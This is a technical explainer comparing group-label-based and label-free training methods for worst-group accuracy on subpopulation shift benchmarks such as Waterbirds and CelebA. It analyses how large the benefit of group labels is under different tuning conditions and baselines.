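# Group labels and label-free methods on subpopulation shift benchmarks

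## Groups, group labels and the methods being compared

Subpopulation shift occurs when some kinds of example are more or less common in the data a machine-learning model is used on than in the data it was trained on. It matters most for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, because a classifier can score well on average and still fail on a kind of example that was rare in training. For example, a network that detects blond hair in celebrity photographs may misclassify more than half of the blond men even though it is right about nearly everyone overall.

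Researchers have proposed many training methods to address this. Some need every training example to be labeled with its kind, which is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) gives the example of online comments, where someone has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Other methods guess the kinds from the data or do without them. How much the labels improve accuracy depends a good deal on which comparison is made, so some terms need defining first.

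### Waterbirds and its four groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a small dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, so the background predicts the class almost as well as the bird does, and a network can learn the background instead. A pattern like this, which helps on the training data but fails elsewhere, is called a spurious correlation.

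An attribute is a property of an example other than its class, here the background of the image. A group is the set of all examples that share a class and an attribute value, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Since the class of each image is already recorded, its group label only needs to give the background.

| Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy after ordinary training |
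|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

The accuracies come from Liu and colleagues. The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022), but the group names here differ because that paper's table appears to swap landbirds with waterbirds and land with water. Its smallest group is 56 landbirds on water, whereas Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give waterbirds on land as the smallest group. The names above follow Sagawa and colleagues, and they fit the 23% share of waterbirds that Liu and colleagues report.

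The training set has 4,795 images. Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so that there are enough birds on unusual backgrounds to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues warn that in an ordinary application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set, which would make choosing a model harder and noisier.

People choose which attribute defines the groups. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the usual attribute is gender, and the smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. To test a slightly wrong choice, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick", added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, and trained a group-based method on the resulting 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7%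 using the right attribute and 37.8% using no groups. In this one test, rough group labels kept about five-sixths of the gain from using the right attribute.

Groups can also overlap. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic, has eight identity attributes, and one comment may mention several of them. Evaluation uses 16 overlapping groups. A training method that needs non-overlapping groups must use a coarser division into four, by class and by whether the comment mentions any identity.

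### From changing mixtures to the worst group

Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$. The training and test distributions are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

$$P_{\text{train}}=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g,\qquad P_{\text{test}}=\sum_g \beta_g P_g,$$

where the weights in each mixture are non-negative and sum to one. Subpopulation shift means that $\beta$ differs from $\alpha$. Nothing else changes: a waterbird on land looks the same in both, and there are only more or fewer of them.

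Usually nobody knows $\beta$ in advance. A cautious designer therefore wants a model that does well under the worst possible $\beta$, which sounds like a hard problem, since there are infinitely many mixtures. It isn't. If a model with parameters $\theta$ has expected loss $L_g(\theta)$ on group $g$, its loss on the mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g\beta_g L_g(\theta)$. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight sits there. Hence

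$$\max_{\beta}\sum_g \beta_g L_g(\theta)=\max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Guarding against every mixture is the same thing as minimising the loss of the worst group.

The table shows this with accuracy in place of loss. Weight the four accuracies by their training shares and the classifier scores 97.3%. Weight them equally and it scores 85.4%. Show it only waterbirds on land and it scores 72.6%, and no mixture of the four groups can push it lower. That last figure is the worst-group accuracy:

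$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g \Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid g\big).$$

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy over classes instead of groups, so it needs no group labels. On images mixed as in training, the same classifier gets 98.0% of landbirds and 95.1% of waterbirds right, so its worst-class accuracy is 95.1%, which would not raise concern. On images mixed as in the test set, where half of each class appears on the wrong background, it falls to about 84%. Worst-class accuracy can reveal a neglected group only when the data contain enough examples of that group.

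The argument about mixtures still holds if a group is missing from training ($\alpha_g=0$), but then there are no examples on which to compute its loss. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four types of shift, including this case of a missing group. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, runs 20 algorithms on 12 datasets.

### Three levels of annotation

Training a model uses data twice. The training set fits the model's parameters. The validation set serves to choose among fitted models: which settings to use, and when to stop training. Group labels can help with either job, and Yang and colleagues accordingly run their benchmark under three conditions:

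- Group labels in training and validation. Every method is available.
- Group labels in validation only. No group label enters the fitting, but the experimenter can still pick the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Such a procedure is label-free in training.
- Group labels in neither, which makes the procedure fully label-free. In SubpopBench the methods that need groups then treat each class as a group, and worst-class accuracy takes over as the criterion for choosing a model.

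The label gap is worst-group accuracy with group labels minus worst-group accuracy without them, and its size depends on which conditions are compared. In Liu and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 91.4% with group labels in both training and validation. Their own method, JTT, reached 86.7% with labels in validation only, and 62.5% when tuned for average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The gap is 4.7 points between full labels and validation labels, 24.2 between validation labels and none, and 28.9 between full labels and none. The two larger gaps depend heavily on the rule for choosing a model, and a better rule than average accuracy would shrink them. The 4.7 and 28.9 point gaps also compare two different methods, and using the same method throughout, or the best method under each condition, would give other numbers. A label gap is therefore hard to interpret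 without knowing which conditions and methods it compares.

### What each method changes

| Method | What it changes | Group labels used to fit the model | Extra settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing; minimises average loss | None | None |
| Group DRO | Weight of each group, continually | Whole training set | Step size for the weights |
| Class balancing | Frequency of each class | None | None |
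| Group balancing | Frequency of each group | Whole training set | None |
| JTT | Weight of examples that a first model misclassifies | None | Length of first training, upweighting factor |
| LfF | Weight of each example, by comparing two networks | None | Strength of the bias in the first network |
| CVaR DRO | Counts only the hardest fraction of examples | None | Size of the fraction |
| DFR | Refits the last layer on balanced data | A small balanced set | Regularisation of the last layer |
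| IRM | Penalises predictors that suit some environments better than others | An environment label for the whole training set | Weight and timing of the penalty |
| EIIL | Infers environments, then runs Group DRO or IRM | None | Choice and training length of the reference model |

### Average loss and worst loss

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training. With $n$ examples, loss $\ell$ and $n_g$ examples in group $g$, it minimises

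$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat L_g(\theta),$$

where $\hat L_g$ is the average training loss on group $g$. The right-hand side shows the trouble: waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight.

Small weight is only part of the explanation, because a large network can fit every training image, including the rare ones. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with the usual settings, it correctly classified 100% of the training images in every group, but its worst-group accuracy on test images was 60.0%. A natural reading is that the network learned the background for most images and memorised the exceptions, which would not help it classify new exceptions.

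Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average with the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \hat L_g(\theta).$$

Jumping to whichever group is worst at each moment makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and let the weights drift towards the groups with high loss. The algorithm starts from some set of weights and repeats three operations. It draws an example from some group $g$ and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss,

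$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell(x,y;\theta)}.$$

It rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. Then it takes an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\, q_g\nabla\ell(x,y;\theta).$$

Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25, the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1, three groups have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2.0. After one update on each group, the fourth group's weight is 0.29. After ten such rounds with unchanged losses, it would be 0.69. In practice, the model improves on the group that dominates its updates, so that group's loss falls and its weight levels off or shifts to other groups. The extra computation takes less than 5% of running time.

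If a network fits the whole training set, every group's training loss is near zero, so the worst-group loss that Group DRO minimises gives no useful training signal. With the usual settings, Group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. Group DRO did better only when strong regularisation or early stopping kept the network from fitting the whole training set. On Waterbirds, a penalty on large parameters 10,000 times stronger than the default gave 84.6% for Group DRO and 21.3% for ERM. Stopping after a single pass through the data gave 86.0% for Group DRO and 6.7% for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because they reasoned that small groups lose more accuracy between training and test. This raised the 84.6% to 90.5%. "Group DRO" in a results table may therefore refer to several different procedures, and ERM under strong regularisation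 is a poor baseline.

### Balancing classes or groups

Balancing replaces the weights $n_g/n$ with weights fixed before training starts. Idrissi and colleagues study four versions, which balance either classes or groups, by either subsampling or reweighting.

Subsampling discards examples until every class, or every group, is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, subsampling groups keeps 56 images from each, or 224 of the 4,795 images. Subsampling classes keeps 1,113 from each, or 2,226 in all. Reweighting keeps every example but draws them at unequal rates. To balance groups, it draws each example with probability proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of the example's group, so a given image of a waterbird on land turns up about 62 times as often as a given image of a landbird on land. To balance classes, it uses the size of the class instead.

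Balancing groups breaks the spurious correlation between class and background, because each class then gets half of the weight within each background. Balancing classes leaves the correlation in place, with 95% of waterbirds still on water and 95% of landbirds still on land. Waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% to 2.5% of the weight because waterbirds were the scarce class, while landbirds on water fall from 3.8% to 2.5%. Any benefit of class balancing on Waterbirds comes from correcting the shortage of waterbirds. Class balancing has a larger effect on the weights in CelebA. Only 15% of people in that dataset are blond, so balancing hair colour more than triples the weight of blond men, from 0.9% to 2.9%, without requiring gender labels.

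Subsampling and reweighting aim at the same mixture but can produce different models. Idrissi and colleagues explain why using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. When a line can separate the classes and there is no regularisation, training converges on the line with the widest margin between them. Only the points nearest the line determine it, so multiplying their weights by any positive number doesn't change it, but removing points can. Reweighting therefore needs regularisation or early stopping to have a lasting effect, while subsampling does not. Early stopping also makes reweighting more like subsampling, because training can end before the model has seen all the majority examples. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the best group-reweighted model on CelebA stopped after about three passes, having seen only 44% of the majority examples.

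For convex losses, Group DRO amounts to reweighting the data with better weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting has the Group DRO solution among its minimisers. This need not hold for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. The paper gives a two-point counterexample in which the Group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. Experiments are needed to tell whether real datasets behave like the counterexample.

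### Using mistakes in place of labels

If a network relies on the background, most of the images it gets wrong are ones where the background is misleading, so its mistakes can roughly substitute for group labels. Three of the methods use some form of this idea.

Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, is the simplest. It trains a first model by ERM for a limited number of passes $T$, and collects the training examples which that model misclassifies into an error set $E$. It then trains a second model from scratch, with each member of $E$ repeated $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

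$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),$$

where the weight $c_i$ is $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ for members of $E$ and 1 for all other examples. With $\lambda_{\text{up}}=1$ this is ERM again. The limit on $T$ is essential, because a first model that trains for too long fits everything and leaves $E$ empty. On Waterbirds the method worked well with 40 to 60 passes and worse on either side. Liu and colleagues set both $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the method is label-free in training but not fully label-free.

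Liu and colleagues compared JTT's error set with the true groups. The set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of it. The reported figures imply that about 27% of the set was landbirds on water and more than half was waterbirds on water. The first model got the waterbirds on water wrong, despite the matching background, because waterbirds of any kind were scarce. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each image in the set with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. The set's group composition therefore matters, while the particular images hardly do, and part of JTT's benefit on this dataset seems to come from balancing the classes.

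*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced LfF, which trains two networks side by side. The method grew out of experiments on coloured digits, with training data in which colour nearly always matched the digit. A network trained on this data to recognise the digit scored 50.3% when colour and digit no longer went together, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. A network trained on the same biased data to recognise the colour scored almost 100%. A spurious attribute harms the network only when it is easier to learn than the real task, in which case the network learns it first.

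The first network in LfF is deliberately biased. It trains with a generalised cross-entropy loss

$$\text{GCE}(p,y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,r}}{r},\qquad 0<r\le 1,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,r}$. With $r=0.7$, an example that the network already gets right with probability 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, and one at 0.1 keeps 20%. Early preferences therefore harden. The second network trains on ordinary cross-entropy (CE), with each example weighted by its relative difficulty:

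$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}}(x)}{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}}(x)+\text{CE}_{\text{debiased}}(x)}.$$

If the biased network's loss on an image is 2.0 and the other network's is 0.5, the image's weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.05 and 0.5, the weight is 0.09. LfF revises these weights throughout training, whereas JTT makes one hard decision about each example.

Conditional value at risk DRO (CVaR DRO) is older in spirit and involves no second model. It minimises the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the mixture weights above):

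$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\ \ 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average over the hardest $\alpha$. Keeping this objective low therefore protects all groups, including those nobody has identified. However, the hardest examples come from across the groups. On Waterbirds the best value of $\alpha$ was 0.2, which is 959 images, or 17 times the size of the smallest group. Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of this set, and that their share fluctuated during training because the method recomputes the set at every step.

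Liu and colleagues suspected that CVaR DRO's constant recomputing of its examples was the problem, and tested this by having JTT recompute its error set during training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with a new error set every 50 passes, 72.1% with one every 20, and 77.1% with one every 10. This is only one dataset, and they say they lack a theory of why a fixed set should be better. But the result suggests that the difference between JTT and CVaR DRO, which look similar, lies in when they choose the examples.

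### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on a different diagnosis. In a classification network, many layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a last linear layer weighs those features to reach a decision. Kirichenko and colleagues, who introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), observed that networks trained by ERM learn features of both the bird and the background. If so, the fault lies in how the last layer weighs the features, and only that layer needs retraining.

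The procedure first trains the whole network by ERM, with no balancing, and then freezes everything except the last layer. It computes the features $z=f_{\text{enc}}(x)$ for a small second dataset in which all groups are equally common, and replaces the old last layer with a new one fitted to these features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this second step as plain logistic regression, which takes very little compute. In the balanced data the background no longer predicts the class, so background features don't help the new layer classify the examples.

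DFR is hard to classify by level of annotation. Yang and colleagues count it among the methods that do not need to know the attributes of the training set, which is true of its first stage. In their description, however, the balanced set comes from the validation set with its group labels, so those labels help to fit the model as well as to choose it. A comparison between DFR and JTT "with validation labels only" therefore compares two different uses of the same labels. When there are no group labels at all, SubpopBench's version of DFR balances the classes instead.

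The diagnosis may also be wrong for some data. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer, and that reweighting the last layer then cannot recover them. They instead fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, and report better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

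### Environments, given and inferred

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) works with environments: parts of the training data between which the strength of the spurious correlation varies, such as X-rays from different hospitals. It looks for features such that one and the same classifier on top of them is optimal in every environment. The usual version adds a penalty to the loss $R^e$ of each environment $e$:

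$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|_{w=1}\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on its output. If rescaling the output would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the model is penalised. Colored MNIST, for example, is a set of handwritten digits in two classes, where colour matches the class for 80% of images in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single scaling suits both. A classifier that uses shape is right 75% of the time in each, because the dataset's creators flipped a quarter of the class labels at random, so one scaling suits both environments and it incurs no penalty.

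IRM needs somebody to supply the environments. A family of methods infers them, by a recipe with three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM.
2. Split the training data according to how the reference model fails. In the simplest version, one part holds the examples it gets right and the other those it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model with a robust method, treating the parts as if they were groups or environments.

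Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, gave the recipe a general form under the name EIIL. For the second step they turn IRM's penalty around. The reference model $\tilde\Phi$ stays fixed, each example $i$ gets a probability $u_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and the algorithm adjusts these probabilities to make the penalty as large as possible:

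$$\max_u\ \sum_{e}\Big\|\nabla_w \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\Big\|_{w=1}.$$

The result is the split under which the reference model looks least invariant. EIIL then assigns each example to one of two environments by sampling from the final probabilities, and trains on those environments with IRM or Group DRO. For large datasets, Creager and colleagues instead sort the examples into bins by the reference model's confidence and divide each bin by class. On CivilComments, this shortcut separated the reference model's errors from its correct answers, which is the same split JTT uses. The two methods differ in the third step, where JTT applies a fixed weight and EIIL uses a robust learner.

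Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on the spurious attribute, the split that most violates invariance puts examples where attribute and class agree in one environment and those where they disagree in the other. On Waterbirds, that would put 4,555 birds on their usual background in one part and 240 on the opposite background in the other. Waterbirds are 23% of both parts. If a learner then gives the two parts equal weight, waterbirds make up 23% of the birds on land and 23% of the birds on water, so the background carries no information about the class, even though no one has labelled the backgrounds. Waterbirds remain underrepresented, so this differs from balancing the four groups.

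EIIL depends on the condition in that proof, that the reference model has learned the spurious cue. Creager and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by varying the share of flipped class labels. When they flipped more than 20%, colour predicted the label better than shape did, the reference model learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM trained with the dataset's own environments. When they flipped fewer than 10%, shape was the better predictor, the reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every noise level with a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, which indicates that the failure came from the learned reference model and not from the later steps.

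The failure is arguably harmless in the extreme case, where ERM learned shape and did well, provided somebody notices and keeps the ERM model. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL was better than ERM but worse than IRM with the given environments. A real reference model will often use both bird and background, so its errors will include birds on misleading backgrounds as well as birds that are hard to recognise or mislabelled. The theorem gives no guarantee in that case, although Creager and colleagues found that the inferred split of Waterbirds still put most of the birds from the two rare groups together.

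Training length makes the condition harder to meet. On Waterbirds, environment inference worked better with a reference model that had not finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn easy features, such as background colour, early in training, which agrees with Nam and colleagues' loss curves. The reference model must therefore train long enough to learn the cue but not so long that it also learns the exceptions. Creager and colleagues suggest tuning training length by worst-group accuracy on validation data where possible, which requires group labels.

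## A controlled comparison on four datasets: does simple balancing match specialised methods?

Balancing adds no settings to tune, and class balancing does not need group labels, so any more elaborate method ought to beat it. Idrissi and colleagues tested two such methods, JTT and Group DRO, against ERM and the four kinds of balancing. They gave all seven methods the same data, networks and tuning budget.

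### One tuning budget for seven methods

The four datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of these words, but 76% of those are contradictions.

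For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of settings and trained a model five times with each, for a total of 7,000 runs. They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for text. They kept the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They therefore used group labels to select the model for every method, including ERM, so the comparison measures only what group labels add in training.

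Each method got the same number of draws, but some had many more combinations of settings to search. On the image datasets, ERM has 105 possible combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and batch size. JTT has 1,890, because it adds six possible upweighting factors and three possible lengths for the first training run. Fifty draws can cover almost half of ERM's combinations but less than 3% of JTT's. This may have hurt JTT's results, though anyone with a fixed computing budget would face the same problem.

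| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 69.6 |
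| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 80.5 |

The figures are worst-group test accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs.

Among the methods that train with group labels, group subsampling averaged 1.7 points below Group DRO, entirely because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averaged 82.2%, while group reweighting and Group DRO both averaged 81.3%. Among the methods that train without group labels, class reweighting beat JTT by 2.1 points, and JTT beat ERM by only 0.6.

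Idrissi and colleagues also tested for significant differences within each of these two families. They found only Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI and the poor result of class subsampling on CivilComments. With five runs per method, the test could easily miss a small difference, so it is weak evidence that the other methods perform equally well.

Group subsampling achieved this with between 3% and 19% of the training data, depending on the dataset. On CelebA it kept 5,548 of 162,770 images. One pass through the data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for Group DRO. Group subsampling also depended least on regularisation. Without early stopping and strong weight decay, it lost 1.5 points, while the other six methods lost between 6.5 and 12. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the extra data. There may also be a geometrical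 reason. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) shows that, for linear classifiers, groups of unequal size skew the boundary and discarding data restores the symmetry.

### How large is the label gap?

The answer depends on which two rows of the table one subtracts.

| Comparison | With group labels in training | Without | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO and ERM | 80.5 | 73.5 | 7.0 |
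| Group DRO and JTT | 80.5 | 74.1 | 6.4 |
| Group DRO and class reweighting (the best mean of each kind) | 80.5 | 76.2 | 4.3 |
| Group reweighting and class reweighting | 78.4 | 76.2 | 2.2 |
| Group subsampling and class subsampling | 78.8 | 69.6 | 9.2 |

The 4.3-point gap is the most useful for someone who has a labelled validation set and is deciding whether to label the training set too. The 2.2-point gap better isolates the effect of the labels, because the two reweighting methods differ only in what they balance. The 9.2-point gap mostly reflects how badly class subsampling did. All five gaps are smaller than the 10.4 to 24.4 points each method lost when Idrissi and colleagues gave up the validation labels and chose models by average accuracy instead.

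MultiNLI provides a check on how precise these numbers are. Its three classes are almost the same size, from 68,622 to 68,897 pairs, so class balancing changes very little. Class subsampling discards just 309 of the 206,175 pairs. ERM, class reweighting and class subsampling are therefore nearly the same procedure on this dataset, yet they scored 67.6%, 68.0% and 64.9%. The 3.1-point spread presumably comes from the settings each random search happened to try, since the three searches ended with different learning rates, weight decays and batch sizes.

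A difference of two or three points on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. The gap between group and class reweighting is 1.4 points on CelebA, 1.5 on Waterbirds, 1.6 on MultiNLI and 4.5 on CivilComments. Only the CivilComments gap is clearly larger than this noise. Still, group reweighting does better on all four datasets, so a small benefit from group labels seems more likely than none.

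Training with group labels also made test accuracy less sensitive to the settings. For the three methods that use these labels, accuracy varied by no more than 2.7 points among the five best settings on any dataset. By contrast, accuracy for class reweighting on CivilComments ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%.

### The exceptions on MultiNLI and CivilComments

On MultiNLI, Group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the negation words are too mild a cue to justify the data lost through balancing. Few pairs contain these words, so the network has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes their correlation with the label completely, but group subsampling keeps only 9,126 pairs, and reweighting with early stopping also uses only part of the data. Group DRO adjusts its weights according to the losses and doesn't have to remove the correlation completely.

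They did not test this explanation. They offer one example, which they call "cherry-picked", where Group DRO responded to a decisive word in the first sentence and the two group-balancing methods did not. Later evidence supports part of the conjecture. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance between groups directly and found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. They explain this by citing earlier work, which showed that the best mixture for this dataset over-represents the majority groups.

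The size of Group DRO's lead is less certain. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) quote earlier MultiNLI results of 73.5% for Group DRO and 72.6% for DFR. DFR fits its last layer to data with perfectly balanced groups, so balancing can apparently come much closer to Group DRO than Idrissi and colleagues found.

The other exception is class subsampling on CivilComments, which scored 51.2%, 10 points below ERM. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random subsampling may discard most of the worst group because that group is so small. They did not test this either, and the counts do not fit it. Toxic comments are the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all 30,515 of them. It cuts the non-toxic comments to the same number, leaving about 11,600 that mention an identity and 19,000 that do not. Under the coarse division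 into four groups, every group still has more than 11,000 comments. The mixture alone can't explain the low score, because class reweighting aims at the same mixture and scored 67.5%, so the cause remains unknown.

The explanation fits Waterbirds better, where class subsampling cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56 and scored 3.1 points below ERM. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) generalised this, concluding that class subsampling does harm when the larger class contains a small group. But the number of landbirds on water can't fully explain the low score, because group subsampling also leaves 56 of them and scored 89.1%. The difference is that group subsampling leaves only 56 landbirds on land as well, while class subsampling leaves more than a thousand.

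### What class balancing does to CelebA

CelebA shows why class balancing helps only partly. The training set contains 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 non-blond women and 66,874 non-blond men. So 2.0% of the men are blond, compared with 24.2% of the women.

Class balancing gives half the weight to blond people and half to everyone else. Men are 5.7% of the blond class and 48.3% of the other, so the share of men who are blond becomes

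$$\frac{0.5\times 0.057}{0.5\times 0.057+0.5\times 0.483}\approx 10.6\%.$$

| | Raw data | Class balancing | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men who are blond | 2.0% | 10.6% | 50% |
| Share of women who are blond | 24.2% | 64.6% | 50% |
| Odds of being blond, women relative to men | 15.4 | 15.4 | 1 |

The last row shows that class balancing leaves the link between gender and hair colour in place. It multiplies the odds of being blond by 5.7, the ratio of the class sizes, for both men and women. A network no longer gains by labelling nearly everybody "not blond", but it still gains by treating men as much less likely to be blond than women. A classifier that used only a person's gender could score 71% on the class-balanced data, but no more than 50% on the group-balanced data.

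An independent rerun on CelebA fits this arithmetic. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, three times with each method. Then, without further training, they multiplied the network's score for each class by a fixed factor specific to that class, chosen on validation data with group labels. With two classes, this only moves the threshold for classifying someone as blond.

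| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy | After moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 34.5 | 82.8 |
| Class subsampling | No | 65.7 | 80.8 |
| Class reweighting | No | 70.6 | 82.7 |
| JTT | No | 75.1 | 82.9 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 88.6 | 90.0 |

Class reweighting recovered two thirds of the improvement that group reweighting made over ERM. Once the threshold could move, ERM, class reweighting and JTT performed almost equally. Moving the threshold multiplies every image's odds by the same factor, as class balancing does in the training data, so most of the difference between these three methods on CelebA seems to come from where the threshold sits. The remaining gap of about 7 points to group reweighting is a better estimate of what group labels in training contribute here,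 though it comes from one dataset and one network. Seo and Han also chose a separate factor for each cluster of similar images, which raised ERM to 87.2% and reduced the gap to under 3 points.

### The baseline decides much of the gap

ERM scored 34.5% on CelebA in Seo and Han's experiment and 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues'. The two experiments used different networks and tuned them differently. Idrissi and colleagues chose the ERM settings with the best worst-group accuracy, including a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand times the smallest value they tried. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, so an ERM model tuned this way has already benefited considerably from them.

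The same effect appears on Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tuned Group DRO, but not ERM, for worst-group accuracy. ERM scored 68.8% and Group DRO 90.6%, a gap of 21.8 points. Idrissi and colleagues gave both methods the same kind of tuning and found a gap of 1.6 points. Someone without any group labels would lose closer to 21.8 points, while someone with a labelled validation set would lose closer to 1.6.

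Izmailov and colleagues also examined what Group DRO improves. They used DFR to replace the last layer of the networks each method had trained, then tested them again. ERM reached 91.1% on Waterbirds and Group DRO 90.0%. Across six datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points after this step. ERM had evidently learned the useful features about as well as the specialised methods, whose advantage came mostly from how the last layer weighted those features.

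Recent comparison tables can look like further replications when they reuse published scores. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), for instance, lists JTT beside Group DRO but takes the scores from SubpopBench and earlier papers. The 2025 experiments by Hill and colleagues are new runs and concern the last layer.

### Balancing only the last layer

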